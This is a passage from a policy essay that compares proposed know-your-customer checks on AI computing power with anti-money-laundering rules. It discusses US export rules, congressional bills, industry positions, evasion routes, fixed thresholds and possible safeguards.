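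The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast a group of chips can work. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed it. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example come to about 158 million units, 13 times the threshold.

The export rule's threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips, unlike Egan and Heim's. A Chinese company with access to 758 H100s is over the limit on its first day, although at 40 percent efficiency it would need about two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4. So the export rule applies to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's threshold does, but only if they have links to the listed countries.

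The customer checks work through chip exporters, which must collect information about how a data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore have to check its customers to keep buying chips, even if its own government doesn't care whether it does. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the data centre later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

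Exporters may also have to check their renters' customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule can apply when a permitted customer rents the chips and then trains or provides AI models for a company in a restricted country. This part of the rule could push AI companies to check their own users. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that online shops use, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

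The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it, although sanctions or other controls might still apply. An American start-up could do the same without any federal customer check on computing power. This is a large gap given Egan and Heim's aim of knowing who is training the most powerful models, since they chose the United States because so much of the world's cloud industry is there.

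### Doubts about the rule and bills in Congress

BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by early December. BIS also claims that a 2023 control already covered data centres that mainly serve a restricted company, and it wants past violators to report themselves. Companies that relied on its earlier advice have reason to challenge that claim.

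Congress may settle some of the doubt through the annual defence bill. In early December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, legislators agreed to include two measures that bear on compute:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.
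- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

Neither was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia had already begun to require some cloud companies outside the United States to install Nvidia's tracking software. It had also told customers that it wouldn't sell to those renting more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. That limit is a percentage, so a very large data centre could stay under it and still exceed the government's threshold many times over.

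### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU uses a compute threshold but puts the duty on developers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. The start-up in the example would reach that threshold after about 29 days. The Act doesn't require the company renting out the chips to identify the customer, so the Commission depends largely on developers to notify it, though records from chip providers could help it find developers that don't.

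When Egan and Heim surveyed other countries in 2023, the British government was warning against unnecessary burdens on AI companies, though it was considering whether to measure compute. No compute KYC law is known to have followed. China has long required real names for services such as internet access and messaging, but this general identity rule has no compute threshold. Chinese AI companies that rent chips abroad are more likely to face questions because of the American export rule than any known Chinese equivalent.

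## Whether compute checks would gather the same support

Cloud companies have mostly opposed broad customer checks on computing power, much as banks opposed wider identity checks before September 11. Supporters so far include politicians worried about China, some AI governance researchers, and film studios that want to identify pirates. The checks could still expand despite the early opposition. Much of the AML compliance industry grew up after the laws had passed, and compute checks could create a similar industry.

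In the table below, "evidence" means that documents or events already show the mechanism operating with compute, "inference" means that the mechanism follows from people's incentives, and "speculation" means only that it could happen.

| Question | AML rules | Compute checks | Basis for the compute column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Banks, and through them their customers | Cloud companies, chip exporters and foreign data centres | Evidence |
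| Who sells the tools? | A large compliance industry | Identity-verification firms, auditors and makers of chip-tracking software | Inference |
| Who uses the data? | Police, prosecutors and tax authorities | Mainly export-control and security agencies | Inference |
| What counts as success? | Mostly reports filed and good grades | Several aims, with no known numerical goal | Evidence |
| How do penalties shape behaviour? | Banks report when in doubt | Sellers demand extra paperwork or refuse customers | Inference |
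| What happens after a failure? | Legislators usually add duties | Officials have widened export controls; domestic checks could follow | Evidence for exports, speculation for domestic checks |

### Cloud companies and the cost of checks

Businesses set out their positions most fully in comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024), whose members include major cloud companies, argued that Commerce lacked the legal authority, that providers would have to check Americans to find out who was foreign, and that "any approach should not come at the cost of privacy". It also expected the checks to take money away from security work.

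In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations said the checks "will do little to address the national security concerns" behind the proposal. They preferred programmes that detect abuse from customers' behaviour, and wanted providers that run them to be exempt from identity checks. They also asked Commerce to limit the reports it would require on AI training to countries of concern. The November 2026 export rule concentrates on listed countries, though there is no evidence that the letter influenced it.

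Smaller companies were at least as hostile. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal because there was "zero substantial evidence in the record" that it would help. One member estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks, which is more than 5 percent of annual revenue for a hosting company with sales of $20 million. Market figures in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) imply that the three largest American cloud companies averaged about $40 billion in revenue in 2024, so even a $100 million programme would take only 0.25 percent of their annual revenue.

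Large providers would therefore gain an advantage over small ones, but their trade association opposed the proposal. Stigler's theory has the same difficulty with banks.

Microsoft supported one kind of customer check and resisted another. Egan and Heim expected Microsoft's support because it had called for customer checks on advanced AI in 2023. A year later, it asked the Commerce Department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). The two positions are compatible if Microsoft accepts checks on a few very large AI customers but not on every foreigner who rents a server.

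The cost estimates also depend on who has to be checked. Commerce expected a check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review. But the survey came from Fenergo, which sells customer-check software, and probably concerned complicated corporate clients. GAO found that American banks and credit unions spent an average of $15 on checks for a new account.

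Checking 1,000 new foreign customers a year would cost a provider $39,000 at Commerce's price and $4.5 million at the highest price in the survey. Even at the highest price, checking only 50 very large customers would cost $225,000, or $4,500 each. A customer training a model on the scale of GPT-4 might spend $42 million on compute, so the expense would be negligible for both the provider and the customer.

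Both trade groups also cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers, and that criminals would buy more stolen identities to get around them. The committee said it had not been briefed on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs, so its conclusion is expert opinion. The conclusion also concerns hackers, who need only a cheap server and can quickly move to another. A stolen identity would be much less useful to someone negotiating a contract for 10,000 chips.

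### Who else has an interest

Identity-verification companies would gain customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says providers would have to hire them because existing sign-up systems can't check identity documents. Fenwick says the 2024 proposal also called for third-party audits. But no identity-verification company or auditor is known to have lobbied for the proposal, so there is even less evidence of supplier influence on compute checks than on AML rules.

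The clearest attempt to widen the checks came from the film industry. In 2021 the Motion Picture Association asked Commerce to cover American customers as well as foreign ones, according to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*. It also wanted the rules to reach payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2024 rightsholders also asked to add companies that register web addresses, as RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024) reports. Studios could use the same identity records to find pirates, though this has nothing to do with training dangerous AI models.

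The government's own aims had multiplied too. President Trump ordered the checks in 2021 after hackers linked to Russia broke into American government networks. According to Allison and Triolo, the plan stalled amid industry opposition, and the Biden administration revived it to monitor AI training. By 2024 it was supposed to hinder hackers, stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip controls, and help the government supervise powerful models. The cloud checks gained two extra aims before anyone had carried out a check, while AML rules took three decades to expand from tax evasion and drug money to terrorist financing.

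Some AI governance researchers advocate compute checks. They have no product to sell, though they gain influence when governments adopt their ideas. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, asked Commerce to check only customers above a high threshold and argued against cutting off whole countries. But they also wanted the government to monitor smaller users and to require reports on models that are dangerous for reasons other than hacking.

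Security officials gain information from compute checks, but evidently not every government agency wants more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November export rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

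Nvidia has a record of resisting controls on its chips. According to Eastland, it led a successful effort in 2025 to remove from the defence bill a measure that would have given American buyers priority. The measure's sponsor said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use its own tracking software, so a tracking law could help spread that software. But it would be speculation to say that Nvidia will lobby for stricter tracking, or that start-ups with rival products already do.

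AI laboratories have mixed interests. Compute providers would have to check them, but the checks might also keep out their foreign rivals. Several laboratories made voluntary safety commitments in 2023, but this isn't the same as supporting checks by their suppliers.

Privacy advocates also object to customer checks. *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (Consumer Choice Center, 2024) argued that the 2024 proposal threatened free speech as well as privacy. CCIA warned that other governments might copy the checks and use them against dissidents and journalists. Both objections are much stronger against checks on everyone who rents a server than against checks on companies that spend tens of millions of dollars.

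### Refused customers and cautious reports

The November 2026 export rule could lead to something like defensive reporting, except that the safe choice is often to refuse a sale. According to Jones Day, an exporter can break the rule by supplying chips while aware of a high probability that restricted companies will use them. Exporters therefore have good reason to demand extra information from data centres, which then have good reason to avoid customers who might cause trouble.

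Suppose a data centre operator in Malaysia makes $500,000 a year from a customer with a large Chinese shareholder. The customer is well below the threshold, but the operator fears a 5 percent chance of losing its chip supply for serving it, which would cost $20 million. The expected loss is $1 million, twice what the operator makes from the customer in a year, so refusing the customer is safer. Banks that closed the accounts of money transmitters made much the same calculation.

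Useless reports should be less of a problem under a scheme limited to large customers. A cloud company with 40 customers above the threshold can report at most 40, even if it reports every one out of caution. Banks and other American businesses, by contrast, filed more than four million suspicious activity reports in 2025.

In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would create something close to a suspicious activity report for the cloud. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), existing law prevents companies from disclosing customers' records to the government. The eleven associations had raised the same legal problem in 2024.

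Reporting would be voluntary, with no penalty for not reporting, so companies would have little reason to report defensively. But if a company failed to report a customer who later caused a scandal, legislators might well make reporting compulsory. That is speculation, but John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, already describes the bill as if it imposed a duty, saying it "will require" companies to protect their products by verifying who uses them.

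A separate bill, described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, would pay whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. This is a better incentive than the one banks face, because whistleblowers would earn nothing from useless reports. But the bill would also give lawyers and informants a financial interest in keeping large fines.

### How evasion leads to wider duties

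A customer can escape a provider's checks by moving to a smaller or foreign provider, splitting its computing among several accounts, or buying its own chips. In each case, officials can say the checks need to cover more.

The move to foreign providers has already led to wider controls. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian company bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*.

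Crowell & Moring describe the House's remote-access bill of January 2026 as a direct response to this kind of evasion. The November rule then restricted the rentals and required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also created a way to add more countries, according to the National Law Review. American companies do not need licences for these five countries but must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the government's description of the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", which officials could also say of the next extension.

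The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split one large cluster on paper, but a customer could still rent from several unconnected companies. Heim and Egan suggested that cloud companies tell the government every six months how much compute they supply to each region, including to customers below the threshold. They also wanted providers to compare information on customers approaching the threshold, using methods that reveal only those who rent large amounts elsewhere. Even a cautious check on large customers therefore soon requires information about smaller ones.

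Customers could avoid the cloud company's checks by buying chips themselves. At an assumed $25,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $250 million, about six times the $42 million rental bill in the GPT-4 example. That would deter a customer who needed them for only two months, but not one who planned to use them for years. Legislators would therefore have a reason to extend the checks to chip sellers.

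These extensions might be justified, just as closing the cheapest laundering channel can be. But Chinese developers can also use Chinese chips, which Telepolis says are slower and use more power. Those chips limit how far tighter checks can raise developers' costs, as cash smuggling does for launderers. Governments could test whether the controls still have an effect by tracking what these developers pay for compute, which should be easier than finding out what launderers charge.

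### A fixed threshold when compute gets cheaper

The reach of a fixed compute threshold could grow much faster than that of the unindexed $10,000 cash rule. In the following example, ten customers can initially each afford to spend $42 million on 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The example assumes that the price halves every two years and that each halving doubles the number of customers who can afford that many operations.

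| Years after the rule begins | Cost of reaching the threshold | Customers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $42 million | 10 |
| 2 | $21 million | 20 |
| 4 | $10.5 million | 40 |
| 6 | $5.25 million | 80 |
| 10 | $1.3 million | 320 |

A company that spends $5.3 million on training would be far below the threshold at first. Six years later, the same spending would put it just above the threshold, because the cost of reaching it would have fallen to an eighth of its original level. Inflation took 54 years to reduce the real value of the cash rule's threshold by the same proportion.

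Prices may fall more slowly than in the example, and there may be fewer small customers. On the other hand, the provider's meter also counts experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so a company could cross the threshold even if its final run used only a quarter of the threshold amount.

The November export rule also has a fixed threshold, based on chip speed. A restricted company with access to 400 H100 chips has a total of about 6.3 million units, roughly half the limit of 12 million. If the data centre replaces them with the same number of newer B200s, the total rises to 14.4 million and the company would need a licensed supplier.

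The comparison with cash is also imperfect because inflation doesn't make a $10,000 deposit more suspicious, but better methods may let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of compute. If ten companies could build a dangerous model in 2026 and 320 could do so in 2036, checking all 320 might make sense. But if society had better defences by then, most of those checks would be unnecessary. A compute threshold based on risk could therefore rise or fall, whereas the cash threshold only needed to keep up with prices.

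### Why compute checks might stay small

Compute checks would apply to few companies. Egan and Heim named five leading providers, and Allison and Triolo estimated that three of them held about two-thirds of the cloud infrastructure market. Egan and Heim also cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide large enough for a major training run, most of which didn't contain specialised AI chips. By comparison, Belgium alone had more than 58,000 people and organisations with anti-money-laundering duties in 2011. A regulator could visit every major compute provider each year, so it wouldn't need to rely on millions of reports to find out what they were doing.

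Compute is also much easier to measure than dirty money, so an auditor could compare a cloud company's bills with its identity records. If 50 customers crossed the threshold and the company had identified 47 of them beforehand, it missed 6 percent. A regulator could learn this in the first year, without waiting for a scandal.

The checks would also cover few customers at first, perhaps no more than a few dozen companies with their own lawyers and accountants, and needn't affect someone who wants to start a blog. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, so its exact level might matter less than it does with cash. This is plausible for the first few years but may not hold as prices fall.

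Powerful companies can also resist expansion. Industry opposition had delayed the cloud checks once by April 2024, when Allison and Triolo predicted that it was unlikely to derail them again. The proposal has apparently stalled again since. The change of president may explain this better than lobbying does, but banks rarely won delays this long after 2001. Nvidia's 2025 campaign is stronger evidence that one company can defeat a specific measure, though the later agreement to include chip tracking in the defence bill shows that such victories may be temporary.

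No body grades countries on their compute checks the way FATF grades them on AML rules, so one of the main pressures behind AML rules is missing. Countries might create such a body later, as Egan and Heim proposed. For now, the United States can pressure other governments through its control of chip exports. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may impose import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion. But allied governments may resist, and French experts warned in 2024 that American cloud checks could strengthen American dominance.

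The possible harm is a more fundamental reason why the comparison with AML might mislead. Suppose that compute checks cost $50 million a year and that the misuse of a powerful AI model could do $1 trillion of harm. The checks would pay for themselves if they reduced the annual probability of that harm by

$50 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.005 percentage points,

or one in 20,000. A government could run them for decades without catching anyone and still have made a sensible decision, much as a homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance and never have a fire.

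However, the same calculation would justify a scheme ten times as expensive if it reduced the probability by one in 2,000. Nobody can observe either reduction, so supporters could use the size of the possible disaster to defend almost any extension. A large potential harm is a good reason to test the checks carefully, but supporters would still need evidence that the checks can stop a dangerous customer, even if no such customer has ever appeared.

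A narrow scheme could also be hard to repeal. Providers would be well organised, but the public would notice little burden, so a protest like that of 1999 would be unlikely. The broader 2024 proposal was more vulnerable to public opposition because, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition read it, it could have affected people who start blogs or store family photos.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

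Legislators could begin by stating what the checks should achieve. For example, they could require providers to identify 95 percent of customers before those customers cross the threshold, and to detect at least 80 percent of the government's test attempts. In a test, officials would use a shell company to order a large amount of compute under a false description. These targets would give compute checks the measurable outcome that AML lacks, but providers might learn to recognise the tests. They could also meet the identification target while approving dangerous customers whose paperwork was in order.

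Independent evaluators would need access to the billing data, the identity records and the government's account of what it did with each report. GAO could do the evaluation for the United States. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for studies of effectiveness and of costs to small businesses, so even opponents might support an evaluation. But agencies could classify the results or fail to record how they used the reports. Small samples would also be a problem. If evaluators examined 50 customers and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, so they would learn more from test attempts to evade the checks than from counting real cases.

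An expiry date would make legislators decide whether to keep the checks. If the checks expired after five years, with the evaluation due after four, supporters would have to argue for renewing them. FinCEN's temporary reporting order on the Mexican border is somewhat encouraging, because the agency reduced the area covered when it renewed the order in 2026. But Congress could also renew compute checks routinely as part of a long defence bill, especially if a recent scandal had made letting them expire look reckless.

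The threshold should adjust automatically, because the Treasury missed its deadline for reviewing the cash threshold by years. Congress could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the largest run grew from 2 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. This would keep the number of customers checked small, but it would exempt models that had been among the most powerful a few years earlier. If those models were still dangerous, the formula would fail at its main purpose. An override for specific risks would help, but officials could use it to bring back a low threshold for everyone.

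Limits on reusing the data would protect customers from the kind of expansion that film studios requested. The law could restrict the use of identity records to export controls and serious AI misuse, ban their use for copyright or immigration enforcement, and require deletion after a few years. A later Congress could remove those limits, and an American law might not stop a foreign government from demanding records held in its own country. Strict limits could also prevent investigators from using evidence of an unrelated serious crime, which would create constant pressure for exceptions.

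Penalties for useless reports would be the hardest safeguard to design. Suppose that one in 1,000 large customers is dangerous, and that the checks flag 90 percent of dangerous customers and 5 percent of harmless ones. For every 1,000 customers, providers would report about 50 harmless ones and about one dangerous one, so around 98 percent of their reports would be false alarms. A fine for each false alarm would therefore discourage the reports the government wants. The government could instead penalise providers that repeatedly file reports without specific reasons for suspicion, but providers might respond by adding standard reasons to every report, which would make the reports longer without making them more informative.
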